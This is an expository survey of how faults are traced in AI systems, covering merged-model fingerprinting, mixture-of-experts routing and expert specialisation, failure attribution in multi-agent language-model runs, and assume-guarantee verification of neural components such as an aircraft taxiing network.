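A merged model's weights still contain evidence of which models went into it. Bin Adil and Aamir use a sample of weights at fixed positions in each model as a fingerprint. Since common merging methods are linear or nearly so, a merged model's fingerprint combines its parents' fingerprints in the same proportions as their weights. In the two-weight example, merging A and B with λ = ½ moves the model from (1, 1) by (1, 1.5), which only half of τ_A plus half of τ_B produces. In a real network, each sampled weight gives one equation and only a few shares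 are unknown, so the solution is usually well determined. But this works only if the true parents are among the candidates and their vectors differ enough. The merge of A and C is identical to the starting model, so no method could detect the merge.

On 15 published models with documented parentage and eight candidate parents, the program identified the parent correctly in all 13 cases where there was one to find, with no false alarms. Picking the single best match is easier than working out how much each of several parents contributed. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes a small test on merged models, made by averaging three image models in pairs and then training the results further. Comparing the weights identified both parents every time, but there were only three possible pairs, so guessing would have been right a third of the time.

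People also merge models that are already merges. A family tree in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) reaches at least the eighth generation. If every merge were an equal average of two models, an ancestor eight generations back along a single line would contribute 1/256 of the final weights, which further training could easily obscure. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merge, to avoid counting merges several times in its statistics. This is reasonable for counting, but anyone looking for the source of a fault would need the omitted parents too.

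Even a complete record of which models were merged can't show which parent model caused a given answer, because it only traces where the weights came from. A parent that contributed 10% of the weights may be the sole cause of a particular failure.

### How a router chooses experts

Builders can avoid summing by using routed experts, a design also called a *mixture of experts*. Many layers of such a model contain a set of small networks where an ordinary language model has one larger network. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. When the vector x for a token reaches such a layer, the router multiplies x by a table of weights to give each expert a score sᵢ. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1,

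pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and selects the set K of the k experts with the largest shares. The layer then outputs the weighted sum

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), for i in K,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. With four experts scoring 2, 1, 0 and −1, the shares are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k = 2, the output is 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x), and the other experts do no work. (Some models rescale the selected shares so that they add up to 1 again.) Most builders use experts for this saving in computation, and train them together with the router. Unlike an orchestrator, the router makes a separate choice for every token in every such layer.

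*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) examines Mixtral 8x7B, a model with 32 layers and eight experts in each layer. Two experts in each layer process each token, which allows 28 possible pairs per layer. A token therefore has 784 possible routes through two layers and 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, through all 32. Most of these routes may never occur, but there are too many to study one at a time.

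A log of the choices is still short, with only 64 expert numbers per token, and it shows exactly which experts produced which outputs. But a reader can't tell from an entry like "expert 5 in layer 12" what that expert computed or which property of x gave it a high score. The log for one token is also only part of the history, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, which went through their own experts. And a selected expert may have contributed almost nothing if its output was close to zero.

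*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* uses a method based on game theory to estimate how much each of Mixtral's 256 experts contributes to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. These estimates summarise results over many questions, so they don't explain why the model gave a particular wrong answer.

### Whether experts match tasks that people recognise

The log would be much more useful if each expert handled a recognisable job. Some early studies found experts devoted to fields such as biology or code, while others found that routing mostly followed grammar or particular tokens. Standard training doesn't require experts to match human categories, and *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that people shouldn't expect them to unless the builders add an explicit objective.

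In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that both early views are incomplete and that experts perform narrow operations. They gave a language model the 20 texts on which an expert had its largest effects and asked it to describe in a sentence what the expert does. They used another prompt to test the description on ten texts where the expert had been active and ten where it had not. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another continues patents and legal documents, and a third responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

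To check that the experts affect the output as described, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 experts in the model OLMoE. In most cases, the target expert was among the eight that did most to promote the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. Neither figure is strong evidence on its own. OLMoE uses eight of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so a place in the top eight requires little more than being selected, and an expert picked at random would be left out 87.5% of the time. The evidence is that the router selected experts more often on sentences written for them than on sentences written for others.

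The descriptions also come from the texts on which each expert has its strongest effects, and the expert may behave differently on other texts. *RouterInterp* (2026) examines what predicts that the router will select an expert. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. For each expert, it takes the 20 features that best predict selection and groups them by meaning. The features fall into many unrelated groups, whereas those of a specialist in one subject would form a single group. An accurate description of an expert's most typical texts can therefore leave most of the router's choices unexplained.

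*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders but finds clearer specialists, in topics narrower than broad fields. One expert specializes in the programming language Java and another in web pages, although both would count as experts on "code". A language model judged that 86.7% of the features sampled for the Java expert were related to Java. These few examples don't show how common such clear specialists are.

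Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings by looking at the neurons inside the experts. They score neuron i of expert e on a collection of texts by

√(Σₜ [pₑ(t) aᵢ(t)]²) × |wᵢ|,

where pₑ(t) is the expert's share for token t, aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activation, and |wᵢ| is the size of the weights through which the neuron affects the output. A neuron scores highly if the router often selects its expert and the neuron then makes a large difference.

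In six models, researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each of several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same field shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Although the top neurons mostly differed between fields, they were spread over experts that also served other fields. Each field did have some experts with more than their share of its neurons, and the router sent those experts more of that field's text.

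The neurons don't match human subject categories exactly, either. Multiple-choice questions and written tasks in the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons on average. Zhou and colleagues also followed three families of models through training. During the main stage, the ranking of neurons kept changing while the ranking of experts looked fairly stable, so a description of an expert could become outdated without any visible change in how much the model relied on that expert. The later stages, which turn a model into an assistant, changed the neurons' ranking very little.

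### Experts that builders train separately

Builders can train each specialist on its own data instead of looking for specialists after training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, did this so that organisations could contribute to a model without handing over their data. They began with a 7-billion-weight model trained on public text. For each private collection, they made a model with two experts, both copied from the public one. They froze one expert and all the shared layers, and trained only the other expert and its entry in the router. Because every new expert had learned to work with the same frozen expert, the team could put them all in one model.

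The router is also built from separate pieces, one vector rᵢ for each expert. Each vector starts as the average of vectors computed from samples of the expert's data, and the expert's score for a token is rᵢ · x plus an adjustment. This is close to the mechanism Drexler proposed for matching tasks to services. Adding or removing an expert means adding or deleting its vector.

The next table gives average scores over 24 tests for models built from public text, mathematics, educational text and code.

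| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 39.6 |
| FlexOlmo without the coordinated training | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with a little extra router training | 47.8 |
| Experts trained jointly, equal computation | 46.3 |
| Experts trained jointly, same data and twice the computation | 51.5 |

Keeping the experts separate did not hurt performance at equal computation, but the model scored 3.7 points below one trained on all the data together with more computation. A larger version had eight experts, including one for news. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

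Deleting an expert gives a stronger guarantee than a test could, because no other weights had learned from its data. Drexler's point about information applies here, since the remaining model would have to infer anything found only in that data, though it may manage to infer a little. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted near-exact continuations. A specialist trained on the documents succeeded for 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert for 0.7%. A public model that had never seen the documents succeeded for 0.1%, probably because some openings leave little choice about what follows.

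Tracing an answer to an expert is harder than tracing training data to one. Mathematical text activates the mathematics expert, but the public expert is often active too, and the combination changes from layer to layer. On some general tests, the eight-expert model beat every one of its experts, so those results come from the combination and should not be credited to a single expert.

Ai2, the institute behind FlexOlmo, presents two later projects, BAR and EMO, as extensions of the same approach to other stages of development. Morrison and colleagues describe BAR, which adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished assistant. BAR scored 49.1 on average, close to the 50.5 they got by retraining one model on everything. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed scores in the other categories by less than 2 points.

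BAR gives up some of FlexOlmo's separation to achieve this. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, compared with 46.4 when training could also change the layers that read and produce tokens. Reinforcement learning required changing all the shared layers. BAR therefore trains a separate copy of these layers for each expert and averages the copies afterwards. Because this averaging merges the experts' changes, deleting an expert from BAR no longer removes everything its data contributed.

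The experts' names are also an unreliable guide to which ones contribute to a task. A model with only the mathematics expert and the original expert scored 55.8 on mathematics, and BAR with all five experts active scored 56.2. When Morrison and colleagues limited the router to two of the five experts per token, the score fell to 23.4. Apparently the router's top choices for mathematical text often leave out experts needed to solve the problem.

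Other designs differ in how much of each specialist they keep intact. Branch-Train-MiX, an older method, averages some of the specialists' layers and turns others into experts. *MixtureKit* (2025) notes that the result is less interpretable than a model whose experts stay whole. It contrasts this with Branch-Train-Stitch, which leaves the specialists whole and trains small layers to connect them to a central model. However, these layers still carry vectors rather than words.

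### Training one model to keep its parts separate

Separate training requires somebody to divide the data into fields beforehand. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces a method, *gradient routing*, that also relies on such labels but trains a single network. The program multiplies the correction signal from training example i along each connection e by a number αₑⁱ, usually 0 or 1. The network still uses all its parts to process the example, but only the parts with a 1 learn from it. A builder could let texts about viruses change only one block of neurons, to know where to look for that knowledge later. FlexOlmo's frozen layers have a similar effect. BAR's tool-use expert shows a possible drawback of protecting weights, since a network can't learn a skill if it can't change the weights that skill requires.

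Training can also encourage modularity without labels. An earlier model, ModuleFormer, did this by adding a term to the training objective that encouraged a close statistical relation between tokens and experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to reproduce ModuleFormer in *EMO* and found that it did no better than a standard mixture of experts and got much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts.

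The EMO model relies on the fact that the tokens in a document are usually about the same subject. During training, the router averages each expert's share over the whole document, picks the d experts with the highest averages, and can send that document's tokens only to this pool. Different documents can have different pools. The program chooses d at random for each document so that groups of many sizes learn to work without the other experts.

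Sending each document's tokens to only a few experts conflicts with the penalty that training usually adds for uneven use of the experts. The penalty is n Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With two experts, the penalty is 1 if each receives half the tokens and has an average probability of one half, and 2 if one expert receives every token with probability 1. When the penalty is calculated over only a few documents, it pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many documents, so that different documents could use different experts while overall use stayed even.

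The researchers trained EMO and a standard model on the same trillion tokens. Both models had the same design, with 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. To test the parts, the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to a subject.

| | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
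| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Loss with a quarter of the experts | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| Loss with an eighth of the experts | about 15 points | about 3 points |

The full EMO model scores 0.8 to 1.9 points below the full standard model on four of the five tests, though Wang and colleagues describe the two as equally good. That is a small loss in exchange for groups of experts that can be used on their own. A loss of 15 points would leave the standard model not far above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions.

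EMO's groups of tokens were also easier to recognise than the standard model's. When Wang and colleagues sorted tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, while the standard model's had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles". This is consistent with the view that experts match human categories only when something in training causes it.

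Wang and colleagues suggest using these groups for monitoring. If a model answered a mathematical question mainly with experts associated with creative writing, an engineer might want to investigate. They also suggest switching off groups for some users, such as groups linked to gambling in an application for children. The results in the table measure what a group can do by itself, so they don't show what the model can no longer do without that group. A quarter of EMO's experts still amounts to a network of several billion weights, so finding the right group narrows the search for a mechanistic explanation but doesn't supply one.

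## Finding the step that failed in systems of language-model agents

Language models that work as a team usually exchange ordinary text, so an engineer can read every message between them. This isn't possible with a router's log or with messages made of hidden states. Provenance is therefore easy to record. Since 2025, researchers have also tested how much these records help with fault attribution, by collecting failed runs and measuring how often a language model can identify the step that caused the failure.

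### A run from the first step to the last

An *agent* here is a language model with instructions for one role and often some tools, such as a web search. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, give a sample run whose task is to plan a first visit of three days to Walt Disney World in Florida:

1. A planner, which acts as the orchestrator, splits the task into smaller ones.
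2. A search agent looks up the theme parks on the web.
3. The search agent looks up tickets. The search tool returns that a standard ticket covers one park per day and a "park-hopper" ticket covers several.
4. The planner drafts a plan with a different park on each day.
5. A verifier, whose instructions are to check whether the plan is feasible for a family, approves it.
6. The planner writes the final recommendation.

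Each agent's answer can become part of later agents' input. Chen and colleagues record the input and output of every step, the raw results from the tools, and how the builders set up the agents. In their collection, Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and a fixed team of specialists, called a language model an average of 29 times per run.

### How small error rates multiply

Suppose that each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time if the earlier ones did, and that any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The whole run then succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If checkers catch and repair a share d of the mistakes, the success rate for n steps with an error rate of p is

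(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

Catching half the mistakes raises the success rate to 60%, and catching 80% raises it to 82%. But if a checker that catches 80% of mistakes also spoils 1% of the correct steps, the success rate is only 67%.

A checker also helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, which is a risk when both are copies of one model. A separate checker may still do better than an agent that checks itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment that presented wrong claims from a model's own reasoning, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. This raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

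One mistake can also lead to others. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents had to fix several bugs in the same program, one after another. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the program, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their earlier changes. This doesn't change the calculation for 20 steps, which counts a run as lost at its first uncorrected mistake, but a failed run may contain many mistakes, which makes it harder to find the one that caused the failure.

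Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how errors multiply under different arrangements of agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test. Each arrangement got a similar amount of computation. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program only joined their answers. In the other three, an orchestrator checked the work, the agents debated each other, or both happened.

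They report that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents and 4.4 with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text in the logs. The failure rate for teams was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that for single agents.

The two measures are easy to confuse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if n agents do separate subtasks and each fails with probability p, the team's failure rate is at most n times p. It quotes 17.2 and 4.4 alongside this bound. But a team's failure rate can't exceed 100%, so it could be 17.2 times a single agent's only if the single agent failed on less than 6% of tasks. In four of the tests Kim and colleagues used, the single agent failed on 37% to 68% of tasks.

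Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. In financial research, where agents could look into different sources at the same time, a team with an orchestrator reduced the average failure rate from 65% to 37%. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, the same arrangement raised the failure rate from 43% to 72%, and independent agents raised it to 83%. A single agent could craft an object by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting. The team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, which used computation without helping to craft the object.

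### The decisive error

To measure fault attribution, researchers need a definition of the step at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the one that most later work uses. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from replacing a mistake at step t with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps as they were. The *decisive error* of a failed run is the mistake at step

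t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 },

which is the earliest step whose correction would have recovered the run. The agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

Suppose the search agent in the Disney run misreads the result at step 3 and reports that a standard ticket covers several parks per day. The planner puts two parks on the first day and recommends standard tickets, the verifier approves, and the visitor gets a plan that doesn't work. A correct report at step 3 would have prevented this, and so would an objection from the verifier at step 5. The search agent's error is the decisive one because it comes first.

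The definition leaves open what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions. If a run contains two unrelated mistakes that would each ruin the answer, the first is then decisive, because correcting it also removes the second. If the agents instead carried on from the corrected step, the second mistake could still ruin the run, so correcting either mistake alone might not be enough. *DCFA* (2026) covers such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, which requires a measure of how badly a run failed.

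Agents also choose their words partly at random, so the same correction may lead to success in one continuation and failure in another. Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) is then a probability, and someone has to decide how likely success must be for a correction to count as fixing the failure.

### When the checker takes the blame

Chen and colleagues use a different rule in TraceElephant, their collection of failed runs. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and treat a mistake as recoverable while a later agent is still explicitly responsible for catching it. In the Disney run, the verifier had to check whether the plan was feasible, so the run could still have succeeded until the verifier approved the plan. Under this rule, the failure occurred at step 5, with the verifier, rather than at step 3, with the search agent.

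Now suppose the verifier had been told only to check that the plan filled three days, and all the agents wrote the same messages as before. No agent after step 3 would have been responsible for catching the mistake about tickets, so the search agent would be at fault under TraceElephant's rule. The culprit changes only because the verifier's instructions did, since the search agent's mistake and its effect are the same. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the search agent is at fault in both cases.

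Chen and colleagues also give a formal definition, in which failure is inevitable once every possible continuation fails. Under a literal reading, the last step of almost any run would be to blame, because a language model might always happen to notice a mistake before then. The assigned duties prevent this by determining which rescues count.

Both answers are useful to someone repairing the system, because a better search agent would have avoided this mistake, and a better verifier might also catch mistakes by other agents. The agents' duties serve as a partial specification. The verifier's instructions establish that it should have objected to this Disney plan, even though no rule determines which plan is best.

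### How often a model finds the right step

Zhang and colleagues' collection, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, on tasks that mostly involve finding and combining information. Of these runs, 58 come from Magentic-One and 126 from teams of agents that a program assembled for a particular question. Three experts identified the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each run. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and they were at first uncertain about 15% to 30% of their answers.

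The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to do the same. It named the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when it received the whole log at once. Its best result for the step was 14.2%, when it received the log one step at a time. Random guessing would be right 20.6% of the time for the agent and 11.6% for the step, so GPT-4o was much better than chance at the first task and barely better at the second. On the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy on the step was close to zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that, with attribution this weak, people can have a complete and precise log and still attach the wrong explanation to it.

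The answers were more useful in aggregate. Every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in Magentic-One. A team could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even if many of the individual answers were wrong.

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. TraceElephant records both for 220 failed runs from three systems. The next table shows how GPT-4o's accuracy depended on the information it received.

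| Information given to the judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and the ability to replay the run | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Engineers need the inputs because the order of the messages doesn't show what information an agent had when it acted. If the verifier approves a faulty plan, it may have overlooked the ticket rules or never received them, and an engineer can find out which only by checking its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that the outputs alone aren't enough for developers to reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When.

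In these tests, GPT-4o also received the task's correct answer or the results of software tests. Without this information, its scores with the full record fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. In Magentic-One, GPT-4o found the right step for 52% of the failures that began in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those that began in the first third. A likely reason for the gap, given in the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), is that mistakes often spread through later messages before they become visible.

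### How far experts agree

TraceElephant's three experts did not always agree. Chen and colleagues measured their first-round agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

That discussion may hide real differences of opinion. For a collection of 289 failed runs described in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, In, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure, without giving them a common view of what the agents should have done. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first and count it as a mistake if they start by writing code, while another might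 accept both approaches.

In and colleagues conclude that the low scores in earlier studies come mainly from insisting on a single step as the cause of failure. When they asked models several times and accepted any step that matched an expert's view, the models did well. They are right to object to marking a defensible answer as wrong, but allowing several guesses and several acceptable answers also makes the test easier. Matching an expert's opinion also doesn't establish that the run would have succeeded if the step had been corrected.

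### The system with only one agent

One of TraceElephant's three systems, SWE-Agent, is a single language model that repairs software using tools. Chen and colleagues treated its planning, coordination and tool use as separate components so that they could apply the same labels to it as to the other two systems.

| System | Failed runs | Right agent or component | Right step | Right step with replay |
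|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (assembles a team for each task) | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| Magentic-One (fixed team) | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% | 33.0% |
| SWE-Agent (one agent) | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% | 34.1% |

Failures of the single agent, SWE-Agent, were about as hard to locate as those of the teams. They should have been easier to locate if the difficulty came mainly from having several agents. The results better fit the explanation that each step depends on a long history of text and has no specification of its own. This is also true of a single agent, whose steps may be even more strongly linked because each can draw on everything that came before.

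However, the comparison is a weak test of this explanation. SWE-Agent worked on software while the teams answered general questions, and the runs may differ in length and in the number of plausible sources of the failure. With only 44 runs, each run accounts for 2.3 percentage points. A better experiment would give the same tasks to a single agent and to a team, keep the number of steps similar, and compare how often people or models found the fault.

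### Newer judges and better methods

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, produced most of these scores. It was nearly two years old when TraceElephant appeared in April 2026 and is now almost two and a half. Chen and colleagues also tried several other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were among the better judges.

Later work has raised the scores on Who&When considerably. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, published a method in October 2026 that starts from the point where the failure becomes visible and works backwards:

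1. A language model identifies which steps used information from which earlier steps.
2. Starting from the visible failure, the program follows these links back to every step that could have contributed to it.
3. The model then goes through those steps in order and notes where an error first appears, where it is passed on and where an agent corrects it.
4. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful approach.
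5. From at most four candidates, the model chooses the step whose repair it thinks would have prevented the failure.

With GPT-4o as the judge, this method named the right agent in 74.14% of the Magentic-One runs and the right step in 32.76%. The best earlier method found the right step in 29.31%, or two fewer of the 58 runs. For the automatically assembled teams, whose logs have at most ten steps, this method named the right agent in 66.67% of cases and the right step in 50.00%, while the best earlier method found the right step in 45.60%. The search for loops mattered most for these teams, where accuracy on the step fell from 50% to 33.33% without it.

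In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network on thousands of failed runs to estimate how likely each agent and step is to be at fault. They also tested newer language models, both alone and with the network's estimates as hints. The next table combines results from all three studies, weighting each of the 184 runs in Who&When equally. None of the judges received the task's correct answer.

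| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 24% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (Zhang and colleagues) | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 28% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole log at once (Jiang and colleagues) | 59% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with hints from the network (Jiang and colleagues) | 67% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, tracing how errors spread (Liao and colleagues) | 69% | 45% |

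The newer model found the right step about twice as often as GPT-4o when both received the whole log at once, and both specialised methods roughly doubled the newer model's score. So the low scores of 2025 were partly due to the judges and how researchers used them. But the best method still misses the step in more than half the runs, and none of these studies tested the strongest models now available.

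When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with each of three newer models, their method found the right step less often, scoring 25% to 29% on Magentic-One and about 40% on the assembled teams. One possible reason is that they had developed their instructions with GPT-4o. The instructions also include rules for dividing responsibility between agents, such as one that writes a plan and one that carries it out, so part of the method's success may come from following the same conventions as the experts who labelled the runs.

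Trained networks do worse on unfamiliar systems. On runs similar to its training data, Jiang and colleagues' network, used alone, identified the agent at fault 81% of the time and the step that failed 63% of the time. On Who&When, the figures were 46% and 20%.

### Several faults and kinds of failure

Several agents can together cause a run to fail, as several components did in the captioner. *POIROT* (2026) studies a system for planning medical rehabilitation, in which any combination of seven parts, including agents and equipment, may be at fault. That gives 2⁷ = 128 possible answers, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time.

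Jiang and colleagues tested their network on runs with one or more faulty agents, covering 14 kinds of failure. It was much better at identifying the faulty agents than at also identifying how they had failed. Its F1 score, which would be 100 if it found every fault and reported no false ones, was 86 for naming the agents and 32 for naming both the agents and their kinds of failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 73 and 11 on the same two tasks.

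Researchers began listing types of failure before they tried to find the exact step that failed. The best-known list for teams of agents, MAST, has 14 types. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that the MAST study examined more than 1,600 runs and found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as the mistakes of individual models. The same review describes a separate study of 10,000 runs, which found that a badly specified plan does more damage than no plan.

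Such lists help engineers decide what to watch for, but a type of failure that is common in failed runs didn't necessarily cause them to fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that MAST's creators often found verification failures in successful runs too. To tell whether missed checks cause failures, researchers would at least have to compare how often they occur in failed and successful runs, and preferably add the missing check and rerun the task.

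### Rerunning instead of reading

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an earlier event for a failure should test the claim by returning the system to its state at a particular step, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the same agent continue. Nushi and colleagues tested the captioner in a similar way, but an agent may have edited files, opened web pages or sent messages, and the experimenter has to return all of that to its earlier state too.

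Most of the scores above don't come from such tests. The experts who labelled Who&When and TraceElephant judged from the logs what a correction would have done, and Liao and colleagues' method uses a model to predict this from the logs. Chen and colleagues' replay reruns the system with a changed input at the suspected step, but it checks only the next three steps against the judging model's predictions, so it tests whether the agent's behaviour improves for a while, not whether the task succeeds. The replay located the right step in about six more of the 220 runs than reading the full record did, two in each system.

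Several newer methods continue the run from a changed step or message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of how accurately any of these methods restored the earlier state. In their own experiment, they saved a test environment at 24 points, using a fixed program in place of the agent and tools that sometimes failed at random. The copies restored from each saved state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

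An engineer who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was accurate. Checking only whether the task succeeded would also have missed the problem, because the final results were the same in every case. Such differences might change the outcome if a language model replaced the fixed program, but the experiment didn't test this.

Even with perfect replay, there may be too much to check. If a large group of agents exchanged 70,000 messages, reading each for one minute would take over 1,100 hours, and testing every pair for a joint effect would take about 2.4 billion reruns. The definitions in Who&When and TraceElephant also assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. When many agents work at the same time, two mistakes may have no clear order, so "the earliest step" may not identify a single mistake.

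## Limiting what a component can do when it cannot be explained

Besides rerunning a system after it fails, engineers can limit beforehand what a network's outputs can lead to. They can do this without a mechanistic explanation of the network, by treating it as a sealed box. The aim is a behavioural bound, such as a guarantee that an aircraft will stay on the taxiway whatever images its camera captures.

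### Building a guarantee from two parts

Software engineers have a standard way of deriving such a guarantee, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. One part of a system delivers a guarantee G whenever an assumption A holds. If the other part ensures A, the two together deliver G. In symbols,

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩,

where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two parts running together, and "true" means that nothing further has to be assumed.

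Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and a simple controller brakes when the estimate falls to 3 metres. The robot needs 1 metre to stop. If the network never overestimates the distance by 2 metres or more, the wall is still more than 1 metre away when braking starts, and the robot stops in time. This first premise of the safety argument can be checked by subtraction. The second premise is that the network's overestimates do stay below 2 metres on every image it will ever receive.

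The assumption allows any underestimate, because underestimates only make the robot stop early. It is the *weakest assumption* that works, since a larger overestimate could let the robot reach the wall. A stricter assumption would exclude networks that are safe enough. Suitable assumptions are usually much harder to find. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), a white paper that proposed the method for systems containing neural networks, calls finding them the main challenge.

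### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system for guiding aircraft along taxiways. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line in degrees. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

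Nobody can mathematically describe every photograph the camera might take, so the researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images, sorted positions into five zones and headings into three, and counted the mistakes. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet classified its heading as straight 67.5% of the time, left 30.4%, and right 2.1%. A *model checker*, a program that works through every course a system can take, then used these rates to compute the probability of an unsafe state.

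The first two decisions are simple enough to work out by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. From the published rates, the chance that TaxiNet's mistakes lead the controller to turn right is 26.6%. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and heading right, and the chance that it turns right again is 3.7%. In this simplified model, a second right turn takes it past 35 degrees. The probability of turning too far within two decisions is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. (Two left turns are so unlikely that they hardly affect the result.)

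Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard. On a separate set of 5,554 images, they searched for patterns in TaxiNet's internal numbers that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern appeared in 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong about all of them. Engineers can use such a pattern without knowing what it means. When it appears, the system discards the image and takes another. The system stops after a fixed number of failures in a row, set at ten in the published model.

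| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images the system uses | 100% | 82.1% |
| Correct heading | 70% | 76% |
| First decision is a right turn | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Second decision is a right turn after the first | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Turned too far within two decisions | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Applying the same calculation to the published rates gives the last three rows. The guard more than halves the risk, although it improves the network's accuracy only moderately.

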